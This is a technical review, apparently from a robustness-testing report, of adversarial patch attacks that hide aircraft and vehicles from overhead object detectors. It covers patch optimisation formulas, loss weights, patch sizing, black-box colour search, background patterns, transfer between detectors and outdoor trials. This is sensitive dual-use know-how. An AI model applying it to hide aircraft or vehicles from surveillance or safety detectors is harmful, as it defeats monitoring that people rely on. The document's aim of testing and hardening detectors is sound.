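A simulated patch test uses a digital attack in place of a physical one. The tester pastes a pattern into stored images, at places where someone could lay a sheet or paint a panel, and counts how many aircraft the detector no longer finds. Unlike most pixel attacks, a single pattern normally has to work on hundreds of images without further tuning. Computing a pattern can take a day or more, but printing it and flying a camera over it costs far more, so simulation is a sensible way to choose patterns for outdoor trials. As with other digital attacks, the results tend to overstate how well the attack would work physically.

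### How to compute a patch

Most patch attacks on aircraft detectors are based on a 2019 method by Thys and colleagues, which hid people from YOLOv2, an early one-stage detector. The tester starts with a square of random colours, pastes it onto the aircraft in a batch of training images and runs the detector. The tester then uses the gradient to change each colour slightly in the direction that lowers the detector's scores, keeps the detector's parameters fixed and repeats the process with the next batch. After a few hundred passes through the training images, the tester measures the patch's effect on images that weren't used to compute it.

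Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, wrote the method out for aircraft and called their version AP-PA. Pasting a patch p into an image x gives

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(p)

M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the patch replaces the image inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged. T stands for the changes made to the patch as it is added to the image, such as shrinking, rotation and changes in lighting.

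Aircraft differ in size, so AP-PA scales the patch to each one. If the aircraft's bounding box is w by h pixels and the patch should have a fraction r of the box's area, then

side of patch = √(r × w × h)

For a box of 120 by 120 pixels and r = 0.04, the patch is 24 pixels wide.

A patch pasted at full contrast into a hazy image does not look the way a camera would record it. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) addresses this by matching the patch's appearance to the conditions in the background image. The researchers tested the method on aerial scenes rendered by a graphics engine, where they could control the light and weather.

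The pattern also has to work at more than one angle and brightness. Expectation over transformation draws a new random T at every step and lowers the average score over the draws. Suppose an aircraft's objectness scores at three headings are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.80 with pattern A, and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.36 with pattern B. The averages are 0.52 and 0.32, so B is better by this measure. At a threshold of 0.4, B hides the aircraft at all three headings, while A hides it at only one, even though A has the lowest single score.

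The usual random changes are rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise. Their ranges should come from the threat model, for example a few degrees of rotation either way for an aircraft on a marked stand. A range that is too wide weakens the attack and makes the detector look more robust than it is.

The full objective is to find the patch that minimises the average, over images and transformations, of

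L = L_obj + α × L_tv + β × L_nps

L_obj lowers the detector's confidence. In AP-PA it is the mean objectness of the n objects the detector reports:

L_obj = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Lian and colleagues left class scores out because lowering the aircraft score tends to raise the score of another class.

Thys and colleagues lowered only the highest objectness score in each image. If four aircraft score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, only the 0.9 contributes to their gradient, while AP-PA uses all four by lowering their mean, 0.75. But AP-PA averages only the detections left after non-maximum suppression and a threshold of 0.4, so it has the weakness described at the end of the previous section. If the attack lowers the 0.6 to 0.39, that aircraft drops out and the mean of the other three is 0.8, so the loss rises even though the attack has improved.

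L_tv, the total variation, penalises abrupt texture, which a camera would blur away:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − pᵢ,ⱼ)²)

The sum runs over the rows i and columns j of the patch. For a 50-by-50 patch whose pixels alternate between black (0) and white (1) like a chessboard, the sum is about 3,400. For a patch of the same size with one half black and the other half white, it is about 50.

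L_nps, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

L_nps = Σ min |pᵢ,ⱼ − c|, taking the minimum over the printable colours c

The non-printability score sums each pixel's distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable colours, so a pattern made only of those colours scores zero. For a painted panel, the list should contain paint colours instead.

AP-PA uses the weights α = 2.5 and β = 0.01. A tester who copies them should check whether the code divides L_tv by the number of pixels, because an undivided sum of 3,400 would far outweigh an objectness term that never exceeds 1. AP-PA's published pseudocode adds the gradient to the patch, which would raise the loss, but the paper's text describes minimising it. Anyone re-implementing the method should follow the text.

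### The first aircraft patches

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues sought an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over something as large as an aircraft. They worked for the Dutch research organisation TNO, the defence ministry and several universities. They knew of no earlier attack that hid objects in aerial imagery from a detector. They attacked a public YOLOv2 detector trained on DOTA, computing each patch from 2,200 image tiles and testing it on 850 others. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on a 2017 graphics card.

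Their large patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as tall as the aircraft's bounding box. It cut average precision (AP) to 5.6, but a noise patch of the same size cut it to 52.3, so nearly half of the damage came from covering the aircraft. A patch half as wide cut AP to 37.8, while noise of that size left it at 94.0. The pattern therefore accounts for 56 points of AP with the small patch and 47 with the large one, which makes the small patch better evidence that the pattern matters. On an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan, the small patch would be 3.6 metres wide, or 12 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres.

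Several variations of the attack were less effective. A large patch beside the aircraft lowered AP only to 83.3, compared with 99.0 for noise. A small patch with duller colours did much less damage than the colourful one, which is a disadvantage for an attacker targeting satellite imagery, because satellites' colour bands have the coarsest resolution. Two smaller patches with about the same total area were no more effective than one.

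A mismatch in size also made the patch less effective. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the small patch's size, its advantage over noise fell to 23.6 points, less than half that of the patch made for that size. Resisting a patch computed for another size is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, scaled the patch's width and height to each aircraft to handle variation in aircraft size. They also changed the loss by deleting the aircraft from the image's labels and minimising the detector's own training loss for confidence. This pushes the confidence of every candidate box over an aircraft towards zero, including boxes that would not appear in the final list.

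Their patch lowered YOLOv3's AP for aircraft from 93.1 to 44.9 on DOTA, from 88.1 to 64.2 on NWPU VHR-10 and from 92.0 to 71.8 on RSOD. The drop on DOTA was 20.5 points larger than with the highest-score loss and the same scaling, so the choice of loss can greatly affect how well a patch works. The average AP for other objects in the same images fell by only 1.4 points on DOTA and 3.3 on NWPU, so a tester who looked only at a score averaged over all classes could miss the attack.

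Lu and colleagues compared the patch with clean images and two older attacks but not with noise, so their transfer results are hard to interpret. A patch computed on YOLOv3 lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on DOTA by 20.5 points, which the paper counts as successful transfer. In the AP-PA experiments a year later, a patch of plain noise lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 18.6 points. The patch sizes and images differed, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but much of the apparent transfer could come from covering part of the aircraft.

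### What AP-PA's table shows

Lian and colleagues ran the broadest simulated test of that period. They trained ten detectors on DOTA, used RSOD images to compute a separate patch against each one, and tried every patch on every detector.

They set AP on clean images to 100 by treating each detector's own clean detections as the correct answers. This isolates the effect of the patch but changes what AP measures. Aircraft that the detector already missed are left out, and false alarms in the clean image count as aircraft it should find again. If a detector finds 85 of 100 real aircraft without a patch and keeps 74% of those detections with one, it finds only about 63 of the 100.

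The table gives the white-box results, in which each detector faces the patch computed against it, and the results for noise.

| Detector | Noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Difference | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.19 | 6.33 | 87.86 | 20.72 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.09 | 59.24 | 35.85 | 64.50 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.88 | 83.94 | 10.94 | 39.41 |
| YOLOv5s | 95.24 | 63.60 | 31.64 | 60.68 |
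| YOLOv5m | 96.37 | 73.53 | 22.84 | 55.21 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.71 | 72.08 | 24.63 | 54.17 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.60 | 73.90 | 22.70 | 62.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.42 | 32.90 | 48.52 | 30.27 |
| SSD | 75.72 | 25.14 | 50.58 | 44.62 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.05 | 73.61 | 15.44 | 57.91 |

The paper's abstract reports drops in AP of up to 87.86% in the white-box setting and 85.48% in the black-box setting. Both are percentage-point drops for YOLOv2, measured from its AP of 94.19 with noise. The white-box patch lowered AP to 6.33, and a black-box patch computed on YOLOv5x lowered it to 8.71. YOLOv2 was the oldest YOLO detector in the test and by far the easiest to fool, and almost any patch worked on it. The median white-box drop over the ten detectors is 28 points.

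Measuring against noise was the right choice, because covering the aircraft affects some detectors much more than others. SSD, another early one-stage detector, lost 24 points to noise alone, about a third of its total loss under the optimised patch, while YOLOv5l lost three points to noise.

The higher scores in the table do not prove that a detector is robust. Some patches transferred from other detectors lowered AP more than the white-box patches did, a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. YOLOv5n had an AP of 83.94 under its own patch but 75.36 under the patch computed for YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN had an AP of 32.90 under its own patch and 29.63 under the patch computed for Swin Transformer.

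In AP-PA's main experiments, Lian and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 coloured squares. They also tried 150 by 150, and these finer patches were usually about as effective. Some were much less effective. Swin Transformer still had an AP of 86.47 under the finer version of the patch made to attack it, compared with 73.61 under the coarser one. Lu and colleagues also got their best results from a pattern only 30 squares wide. An attacker of satellite images may therefore lose little by using a coarse pattern.

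Using AP-PA instead of an older attack method changed the results less than changing the detector did. On YOLOv2, the older method of Thys and colleagues left AP at 9.64, 3.3 points higher than AP-PA did, and on YOLOv5n it lowered AP more than AP-PA did. The detectors all date from 2021 or before, so an operator with a newer one can use the same method but should not expect the same numbers.

### Hiding an aircraft without touching it

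Seven of the ten detectors in AP-PA's test did worse with the patch beside the aircraft than with it on top. This is the opposite of the 2020 result on YOLOv2, a detector against which the patch on the aircraft was much stronger in both studies. Lian and colleagues ran no noise control for the patches beside aircraft, reasoning that these patches do not cover the aircraft. But such a patch can still cover a neighbouring aircraft on a crowded apron, or a shadow that helps the detector. The detector may also report the patch itself as an aircraft, which lowers AP without hiding anything. When Adhikari and colleagues ran the control on YOLOv2, the score fell by only one point, but other detectors may respond differently, and the control is easy to run.

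A patch can hide an object it does not touch because a detector bases each score on a region larger than the object. Its training images show aircraft mostly on concrete, near painted lines and other aircraft, so it can learn to use those surroundings as evidence of an aircraft. Suppose the pixels of an aircraft add 3 to a box's raw score and ordinary concrete adds 1, for a total of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. If a pattern on the ground changes the surroundings' contribution from +1 to −5, the total falls to −2 and the confidence to 0.12, so the detector no longer reports the aircraft even though its pixels still add 3.

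A patch has less effect the farther it is from the aircraft. Lu and colleagues also tried DPatch, an older attack that puts its pattern in a corner of the image, and it lowered the AP for aircraft on DOTA by only 1.7 points. An attacker therefore has to place a patch close to the aircraft, and a tester can usually ignore patterns far out on the grass.

The contextual background attack (CBA) goes furthest by surrounding the aircraft with the pattern. Lian and colleagues (2023) photographed a model aircraft on a black backdrop, used its outline as a mask and optimised only the pixels outside it. The finished pattern has an aircraft-shaped gap for the real aircraft. It covers about as much ground as the aircraft's bounding box, roughly 36 by 40 metres for a Boeing 737, so only somebody who controls the apron could use it at full size.

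In simulation, the researchers pasted the whole square, including both the pattern and the photographed model, next to each real aircraft and lowered the detector's scores for the model and the real aircraft. They could not place the pattern under the real aircraft because aircraft vary in shape and the pattern would have covered parts of them.

Their digital results therefore describe aircraft near the pattern, not aircraft parked on it. When each detector was tested against its own patch, CBA lowered AP more than AP-PA's patch beside the aircraft on only two of the ten detectors, Faster R-CNN (28.8 against 30.3) and SSD (39.7 against 44.6). On YOLOv2, AP was 62.6 with CBA and 20.7 with AP-PA. The comparison reverses in the scale-model trials in the next section, which is a good reason not to rank patterns by simulation alone.

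### Plain colours and patches that survive resizing

*ColorFD*, the most informative recent test, places four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft and searches for the best positions and colours using only the detector's output, without gradients. Each square has two coordinates and three colour values, so the search sets about 20 numbers per aircraft, compared with 7,500 for an AP-PA patch.

The search method is differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidate layouts and proposes new ones with the formula

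v = x₁ + F × (x_best − x) + F × (x₂ − x₃)

Here x is the current layout, x_best is the best so far, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are layouts chosen at random, and F sets the size of the move. Each proposal starts from a random layout, moves in the direction from the current layout to the best one, and adds variation from the difference between two other random layouts. The method then mixes the proposal with the current layout and keeps the result if the detector's total confidence falls. If the total does not fall but one aircraft's score is no worse, the method tries copying only that aircraft's squares.

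An optional first stage narrows the search by sliding a coloured window over each aircraft and recording where the detector's confidence drops most. For twin-engine airliners, these key regions clustered on the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage.

The test used 407 aircraft in 100 images from DIOR, at a threshold of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of aircraft missed.

| Test | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
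|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Noise in the key regions | 6.4 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Bbox-Att, an older black-box attack | 43.5 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| AP-PA, white-box | 69.5 | 59.0 | 89.4 |
| BADEI, a white-box background attack | 77.2 | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| ColorFD, searching the whole aircraft | 71.5 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| ColorFD, searching the key regions | 78.9 | 79.6 | 88.2 |

An attacker who can only query the detector can do about as well as one using these white-box methods. Withholding the detector's parameters from customers would therefore give little protection if they still received its boxes and scores.

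The ranking at the top is less certain because ColorFD leads BADEI by only eight aircraft on YOLOv5u and one on Faster R-CNN, and its results vary from run to run. ColorFD fits its squares to each aircraft in each image, while AP-PA computes one pattern for all of them, so ColorFD's figures apply best to a fixed camera and a parked aircraft. According to the paper, changes of viewpoint or scale can move the squares off the sensitive areas.

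The noise control could also be better, because noise blurs to grey while a plain red square stays red. Part of ColorFD's effect may therefore come from simply having large, bright shapes on the aircraft. Plain squares with random colours and positions would test this. If they worked nearly as well as ColorFD, the detector would be vulnerable to ordinary paint schemes as well as to attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) tests patches against YOLOv8 on the military aircraft of MAR20. Its loss targets the position and class of each box together, aiming to cause both misses and false detections. The average success rate was 78.86%, well above that of random noise, and it stayed above 65% when patches were transferred between YOLOv8 models of different sizes. Because these models are closely related, the transfer results are weak evidence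 of how the patches would affect a detector from another family.

Recent work also addresses resizing. The RAND researchers had found that shrinking a patch by about a tenth could remove its effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, optimise one patch to work over a continuous range of scales and report high success on MAR20 aircraft against YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5l. The title limits the attack to "anchor-based" YOLO detectors, which predict boxes by adjusting preset shapes. Many newer detectors do not work this way.

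*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the loss of fine texture. At every step, the method groups the patch's pixels into larger areas of a single colour, whose borders move as the patch improves. The researchers tested it on people, not aircraft. The patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 92.23 for random pixels. Grouping the pixels only after computing the patch gave an AP of 30.64, a weaker attack than without grouping.

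The benefit did not transfer reliably to other detectors. On YOLOv5s the same patch was weaker than the older one (44.20 against 33.25), and on the transformer detector DETR both patches scored about 51. The idea suits overhead imagery well, but it still needs to be tested on aircraft.

### Choosing the size, placement, detectors, threshold and control

The tester should size the patch according to what an attacker could install. In the earlier example of an apron camera, a 2-metre panel on the side of a van is about 44 pixels square, so the tester should paste it at 44 pixels rather than at a fixed share of each aircraft's box. The test is worth repeating at half and double that size, with a new patch computed each time, to see how quickly performance changes. If recall stays high at 44 pixels but collapses at 50, the result has almost no margin.

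The same scenario determines where the patches go. For the apron camera, the tester would paste panels onto vans in stored frames, at the distances from the aircraft where vans park. A test with patches only on the wings would miss this attack, and AP-PA's results on newer detectors suggest that a patch beside the aircraft can do more harm than one on it. For satellite images of an airfield whose owner may want to deceive the detector, the test should include patches on the aircraft, patches beside it, and a full background pattern.

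Testing starts with a white-box patch against the installed detector, followed by transfer tests with patches computed on a substitute detector. Transfer results depend heavily on the substitute. *AdvSerial*, which attacked pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, found that a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, while patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded on Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. Patches computed on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, succeeded on YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded on Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time.

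A reasonable minimum is therefore two substitute detectors, one from the installed detector's family and one from a different family, with at least one of them a transformer. A patch computed against several substitutes at once often transfers better, and a determined attacker would probably make one that way.

The choice of confidence threshold can change the conclusion of a patch test. In one of Adhikari and colleagues' images of jet fighters, the jets that the detector still found under noise patches scored between 0.45 and 0.78. Under adversarial patches, nearly all the jets scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and the highest score was 0.14. At the study's threshold of 0.4, the detector therefore found jets under the noise patches but none under the adversarial ones. At 0.8 it would miss every jet under either type of patch, and the test would show no effect of the adversarial pattern. At 0.2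 it would still miss every jet under the adversarial patches.

Testing a few thresholds besides the service's own shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), which attacks detectors that combine visible and infrared images, varied the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 and found that its attack on one of them remained stable throughout. Such a result means that changing the threshold is unlikely to be an easy fix.

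Each detector needs its own control patch. In Bagley and colleagues' tests, a patch of random pixels lowered YOLOv5m's AP by 3 points and DETR's by 22. Subtracting YOLOv5m's 3-point drop from DETR's loss under an adversarial patch would have attributed 19 points to the adversarial pattern that came from covering the person. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each network's results with those from its own control patch of the same size.

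Testing an adversarial patch usually takes more than one control patch. Random noise is the most common control, but it turns plain grey when the software shrinks it. A square in the patch's average colour tests the effect of a uniform shape, and a copy of the patch with its blocks shuffled keeps the colours but not their arrangement. If the shuffled copy hides as many aircraft as the original, the detector is vulnerable to colourful objects in general, and an attacker would not need to compute a patch.

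## Testing the detector with printed patterns outdoors

A patch that hides aircraft in stored images may stop working once someone prints it, lays it in the sun and photographs it from a drone. Only a physical trial can show whether it still works, and researchers have run few from overhead. In Australia, Du and colleagues lowered a detector's confidence in parked and moving cars, sometimes by 80%. In California, the RAND researchers found no frame in which their patches worked. A 2026 study with die-cast vehicles recorded no successes at the heights it counted. None of these trials used a full-size aircraft, and the closest substitutes are photographs of model aircraft.

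The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured success differently and their printed patterns varied greatly in how closely they matched the computed ones.

### Printed patches on cars at 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues printed their patches on coated paper and fixed them to the roofs of a grey, a white and a blue car. They also tried three strips on the ground around the grey car and the white car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone, at 25 frames per second, with and without the patches. The detector was a YOLOv3 trained on overhead images of cars.

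Their main measure is the objectness score ratio:

OSR = mean objectness with the patch / mean objectness without it

A ratio of 0.25 means the patch removed three-quarters of the detector's confidence. In simulation, the team measured the average fractional reduction in each car's score, and subtracting that from 1 gives a roughly comparable ratio.

| Scene and patch | Ratio outdoors | Same patch in simulation | Random pattern in simulation |
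|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | Grey 0.25 to 0.34; white 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Side street, around the car | Grey 0.43; white 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Car park, on the roof | Blue 0.21; grey 0.51; white 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

In the side street, the roof patches worked about as well outdoors as in simulation. Covering part of the roof probably doesn't explain their effect, because a random pattern left 71% of the score in simulation. But the team didn't print a random pattern, so this assumes that one would have behaved the same way outdoors.

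The car park results are weaker. On the grey and white cars, the optimised patches did no better outdoors than a random pattern did in simulation. The patch on the blue car worked well, but that car was the only one in the shade, and the detector was less confident about it even without a patch. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of the car and the light. In the side street, where the team filmed both cars in sun and shade, light made almost no difference for the grey car (0.251 and 0.255), and the patch on the white car worked somewhat better in the shade.

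The strips around the car worked better than the roof patch in simulation but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that this is because software places the strips in exactly the right position around every car, while outdoors a small placement error or a change of viewpoint alters how they line up with it. A roof patch would be less affected because it moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, especially as the strips were only 20 centimetres wide, but nobody has tested it by deliberately misplacing them.

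A patch hides the car only if it lowers the score below the detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5, the ratio of the score with the patch to the score without it has to fall below 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. Nine of the eleven outdoor conditions meet that test, but only on average. A mean score of 0.45 could come from a detector that gives 0.9 in half the frames and nearly zero in the others, and a runway monitor would then still see the object every second or so. Du and colleagues therefore also plotted a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames with a detection when the patch is present, divided by the same share without it. This rate is closer to what a safety function needs, although it does not show how long each run of misses lasts.

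The 5,783 frames with patches come from less than four minutes of video of three cars. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector and hundreds of earlier images of the same street or car park. The trial is good evidence that printed patches can work from 40 metres, and occasionally from 60, but it is not good evidence of how often they would work elsewhere.

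### Why the desert patches failed

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports a trial on a property in Kern County, California. A drone followed a Jeep around the site, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), and recorded 22 videos. The team attached patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage. A working patch should produce many false detections within its own area and suppress real ones nearby. These patches did neither, and the detector still found the Jeep, usually classifying it as some kind of truck.

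The team then looked for the cause of the failure. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage worked, so the desert was not the problem. Close-up phone pictures of the prints also produced many false detections, while a picture of a white wall produced none, so printing had not ruined the pattern. But a phone picture of the Jeep with several prints attached showed no false detections on the patches. This left scale and lighting as the most likely causes.

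The print was 40 times too small. The 160-pixel patch that the team had computed on satellite images represented something 48 metres wide, but the print was 1.2 metres wide.

The drone's camera made up for some of this, because its pixels covered less ground than a satellite's. If the camera had a 70-degree field of view, a typical figure, then from 122 metres the numbers are roughly

width of the view = 2 × 122 × tan 35° = 171 m

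GSD = 171 m / 1,920 pixels = 0.089 m

width of the patch = 1.22 m / 0.089 m = 14 pixels

The pattern therefore reached the detector at about a twelfth of the size it was computed for. To fill 160 pixels, the team would have needed a sheet 14 metres wide or a drone flying at a height of about 10 metres. The patch was also smaller relative to the vehicle, at less than a third of a car length wide on the Jeep compared with more than ten car lengths in the satellite images.

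Applying random transformations to a patch during optimisation is the usual protection against such changes. The RAND researchers' attack method normally does this, but they switched the transformations off for every patch except this one, which they resized by random factors between 0.5 and 2. That prepared it for widths of 80 to 320 pixels but not for 14 pixels, so its failure is weak evidence about whether training over the right range of scales would have helped.

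The RAND attack also had a different aim from the one in Australia. Du and colleagues lowered the highest objectness score in the image, which directly hides cars, while the RAND attack raised the detector's total loss, mostly by producing false boxes. In digital tests on a detector trained on drone pictures of a military Humvee, the 160-pixel patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found nearly all the vehicles, along with many false ones, so even a perfect print of that patch would probably not have hidden a vehicle from it. Against a detector trained on overhead images of cars, though, the 320-pixel patch cut average recall to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a random patch, so the same method can hide vehicles in some cases.

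| | Du and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Three cars | One Jeep |
| Height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Images used to compute the patch | The same street or car park | Public datasets of other places |
| Printed size compared with computed size | About the same | 40 times too small for the 160-pixel satellite patch |
| Random changes during optimisation | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise | None, except resizing for one patch |
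| Measure of success | Fall in average confidence | A visible effect on the detections |
| Printed control patch | None | None |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. The strips around the white car in the side street would probably fail by the RAND standard, because a score of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.67 still produces a detection. The RAND team did not report average scores, so their patches could have slightly lowered the detector's confidence in the Jeep without the published results showing it.

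The RAND researchers concluded that adversarial patches do not seem to pose an immediate threat to overhead detection, but stressed that they had not ruled out every physical attack. The scale calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that a patch computed at one size and printed at another will probably fail. An attacker who can measure the scene will avoid this mistake. The desert trial still needs to be repeated from the same height with a patch computed for 14 pixels, to show whether so few pixels can carry an effective pattern.

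### The same outdoor measurements, published twice

The 2026 paper by Woo and Lee looks like a replication of the Australian trial by Du and colleagues, but the two papers contain the same set of outdoor measurements. Woo and Lee describe printed patches on grey, white and blue cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres. Their table of physical results gives the same eleven ratios as the earlier study, row by row, and the caption cites that study. Their frame counts, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, also match the totals from Du and colleagues, who recorded 4,699 + 526 and 1,084 + 1,042.

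Shrestha and colleagues cite the RAND trial and Woo and Lee as two independent studies that point towards a gap between digital and physical attacks, but only the RAND trial adds outdoor data to the Australian measurements. A safety case that listed Woo and Lee as a separate trial from Du and colleagues would count the same cars twice.

Woo and Lee report the digital results as their own, and these broadly repeat the earlier simulation. The roof patch lowered objectness by 73% (71% in the earlier study), and the strips around the car lowered it by 86% (81%). The newer paper also gives mAP, which shows why a random-pattern control is needed. The roof patch cut mAP from 56.2 to 6.0, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.0, so covering the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

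Whether it helps to simulate weather while computing a patch also depends on the measure. The roof patch computed without weather reduced objectness more, but the one computed with weather left a lower mAP (4.1 against 6.0). Anyone comparing printed patterns should choose a measure that matches the hazard before seeing the results.

### Photographs of model aircraft

Model aircraft are a cheap way to put an aircraft-shaped object in front of a real camera. The method works because a photograph does not record absolute size. An object of length L at distance d, photographed with a focal length of f pixels, covers

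L_px = f × L / d

pixels. A 1:200 model of a Boeing 737 has a wingspan of 18 centimetres, and from one metre away it covers as many pixels as the real aircraft would from 200 metres with the same camera.

Lian and colleagues ran two kinds of physical test on AP-PA, the patch method described in the previous section. In the simpler test, they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in a public aerial image. The detector's confidence in some aircraft fell from 1.00 to zero. This checks whether the pattern still works after the printer and camera alter its colours, but software still sets the patch's size and position, which are what went wrong in the desert. In the other test, they placed patches with model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They report that the attack worked for most of the aircraft, but they provide only example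 pictures, with no success rate and no printed control. The pictures show that the attack can work on model aircraft, but they can't be used to compare detectors or patches.

The same group's contextual background attack (CBA), which surrounds the aircraft with a pattern, did worse than AP-PA's patch beside the aircraft in most digital tests, but Lian and colleagues found CBA better in scaled physical trials. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the reversal. Mei and colleagues point out that CBA's digital tests, like its training, place the pattern outside the target, while its physical tests place it in the background area around the target. A ranking from one kind of test therefore need not hold in the other.

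In one published CBA photograph, the detector misses the aircraft placed on the pattern but finds the unmodified aircraft next to them. Putting both groups in the same photograph is worth copying because it rules out light, exposure and camera position as explanations for the difference. The comparison would be stronger if the unmodified aircraft stood on a shuffled copy of the pattern instead of having no pattern around them.

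Two other studies also use patterns that leave the aircraft uncovered. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, report that these patterns transferred well between detectors in scaled trials. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) splits the background pattern into two parts and computes each against a different detector. This approach is a serious concern for an operator whose detector is secret, because the attacker doesn't need to guess the detector exactly.

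Trials with scale-model aircraft can easily overstate how well an attack works if the images are too sharp. Suppose a phone captures 4,000 pixels across a view 1.3 metres wide. Each pixel then covers about 0.33 millimetres, which at a scale of 1:200 represents 6.5 centimetres on a real apron. That resolution is comparable to that of an image from a low-flying drone and more than four times finer than that of a good satellite image. To imitate a satellite with a GSD of 0.3 metres, the tester has to shrink the photograph until the model's wings span about 120 pixels. Scale-model trials also don't reproduce haze, vibration or the way a full-size painted surface reflects the sun.

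Nobody appears to have published an outdoor trial of an adversarial pattern on or beside a full-size aircraft. The 2026 work on aircraft patches described in the previous section, including *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, used stored images from MAR20. For now, any claim about how well a printed pattern hides a real aircraft is extrapolated from cars, models or simulation.

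### What the pattern adds to a plain decal

Shrestha and colleagues were more careful than the earlier teams about printing and controls. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to see which colours their printer actually produced. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then computed two 2-metre decals, one using only colours the printer could reproduce and the other using a standard set of colours not adjusted for the printer's limits.

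Each decal had a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same position. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only vehicles that the network found without a decal, so that the attack gets no credit for vehicles it would have missed anyway. Net attack success is the difference:

net = ASR with the adversarial decal − ASR with the control

The table gives the simulated results for the four detectors.

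| Detector | Adversarial decal, standard colours | Control | Net, standard colours | Net, printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| FCOS | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The optimised pattern hid at most 2.6% more vehicles than a plain marking did. For FCOS, the plain marking alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the optimised pattern's success. In the successful examples that the team shows, scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 would have restored those detections.

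These numbers are far smaller than the drops in confidence in the Australian side street, probably because one decal had to suit every vehicle, work against both a detector and a segmentation network, and still look like a cargo marking. The team computed the decal for views within 8 degrees of the nadir and tested it at up to 70 degrees, but this mismatch is not the main reason, because RetinaNet's results stayed close to the control at every angle. The segmentation networks, which label every pixel, were much easier to fool, with a net success of up to 0.596, although the network with that highest figure found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. Segmentation results are therefore not a reliable way to predict how a detector will behave.

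The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 2,534 test images show only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, that the team had kept out of the optimisation. To calculate a confidence interval, the researchers repeatedly drew three vehicles at random, allowing repeats, and recomputed the result each time. The chance of drawing one particular vehicle three times is (1/3)³, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves in its lower tail. If the decal had no effect on just one of the three vehicles, the interval would therefore include zero. Changing this would require more vehicles, rather than more images of the same three.

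### How much can no successes show?

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal at model scale and put it on two die-cast vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs indoors and on a driveway, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. Twenty-one pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

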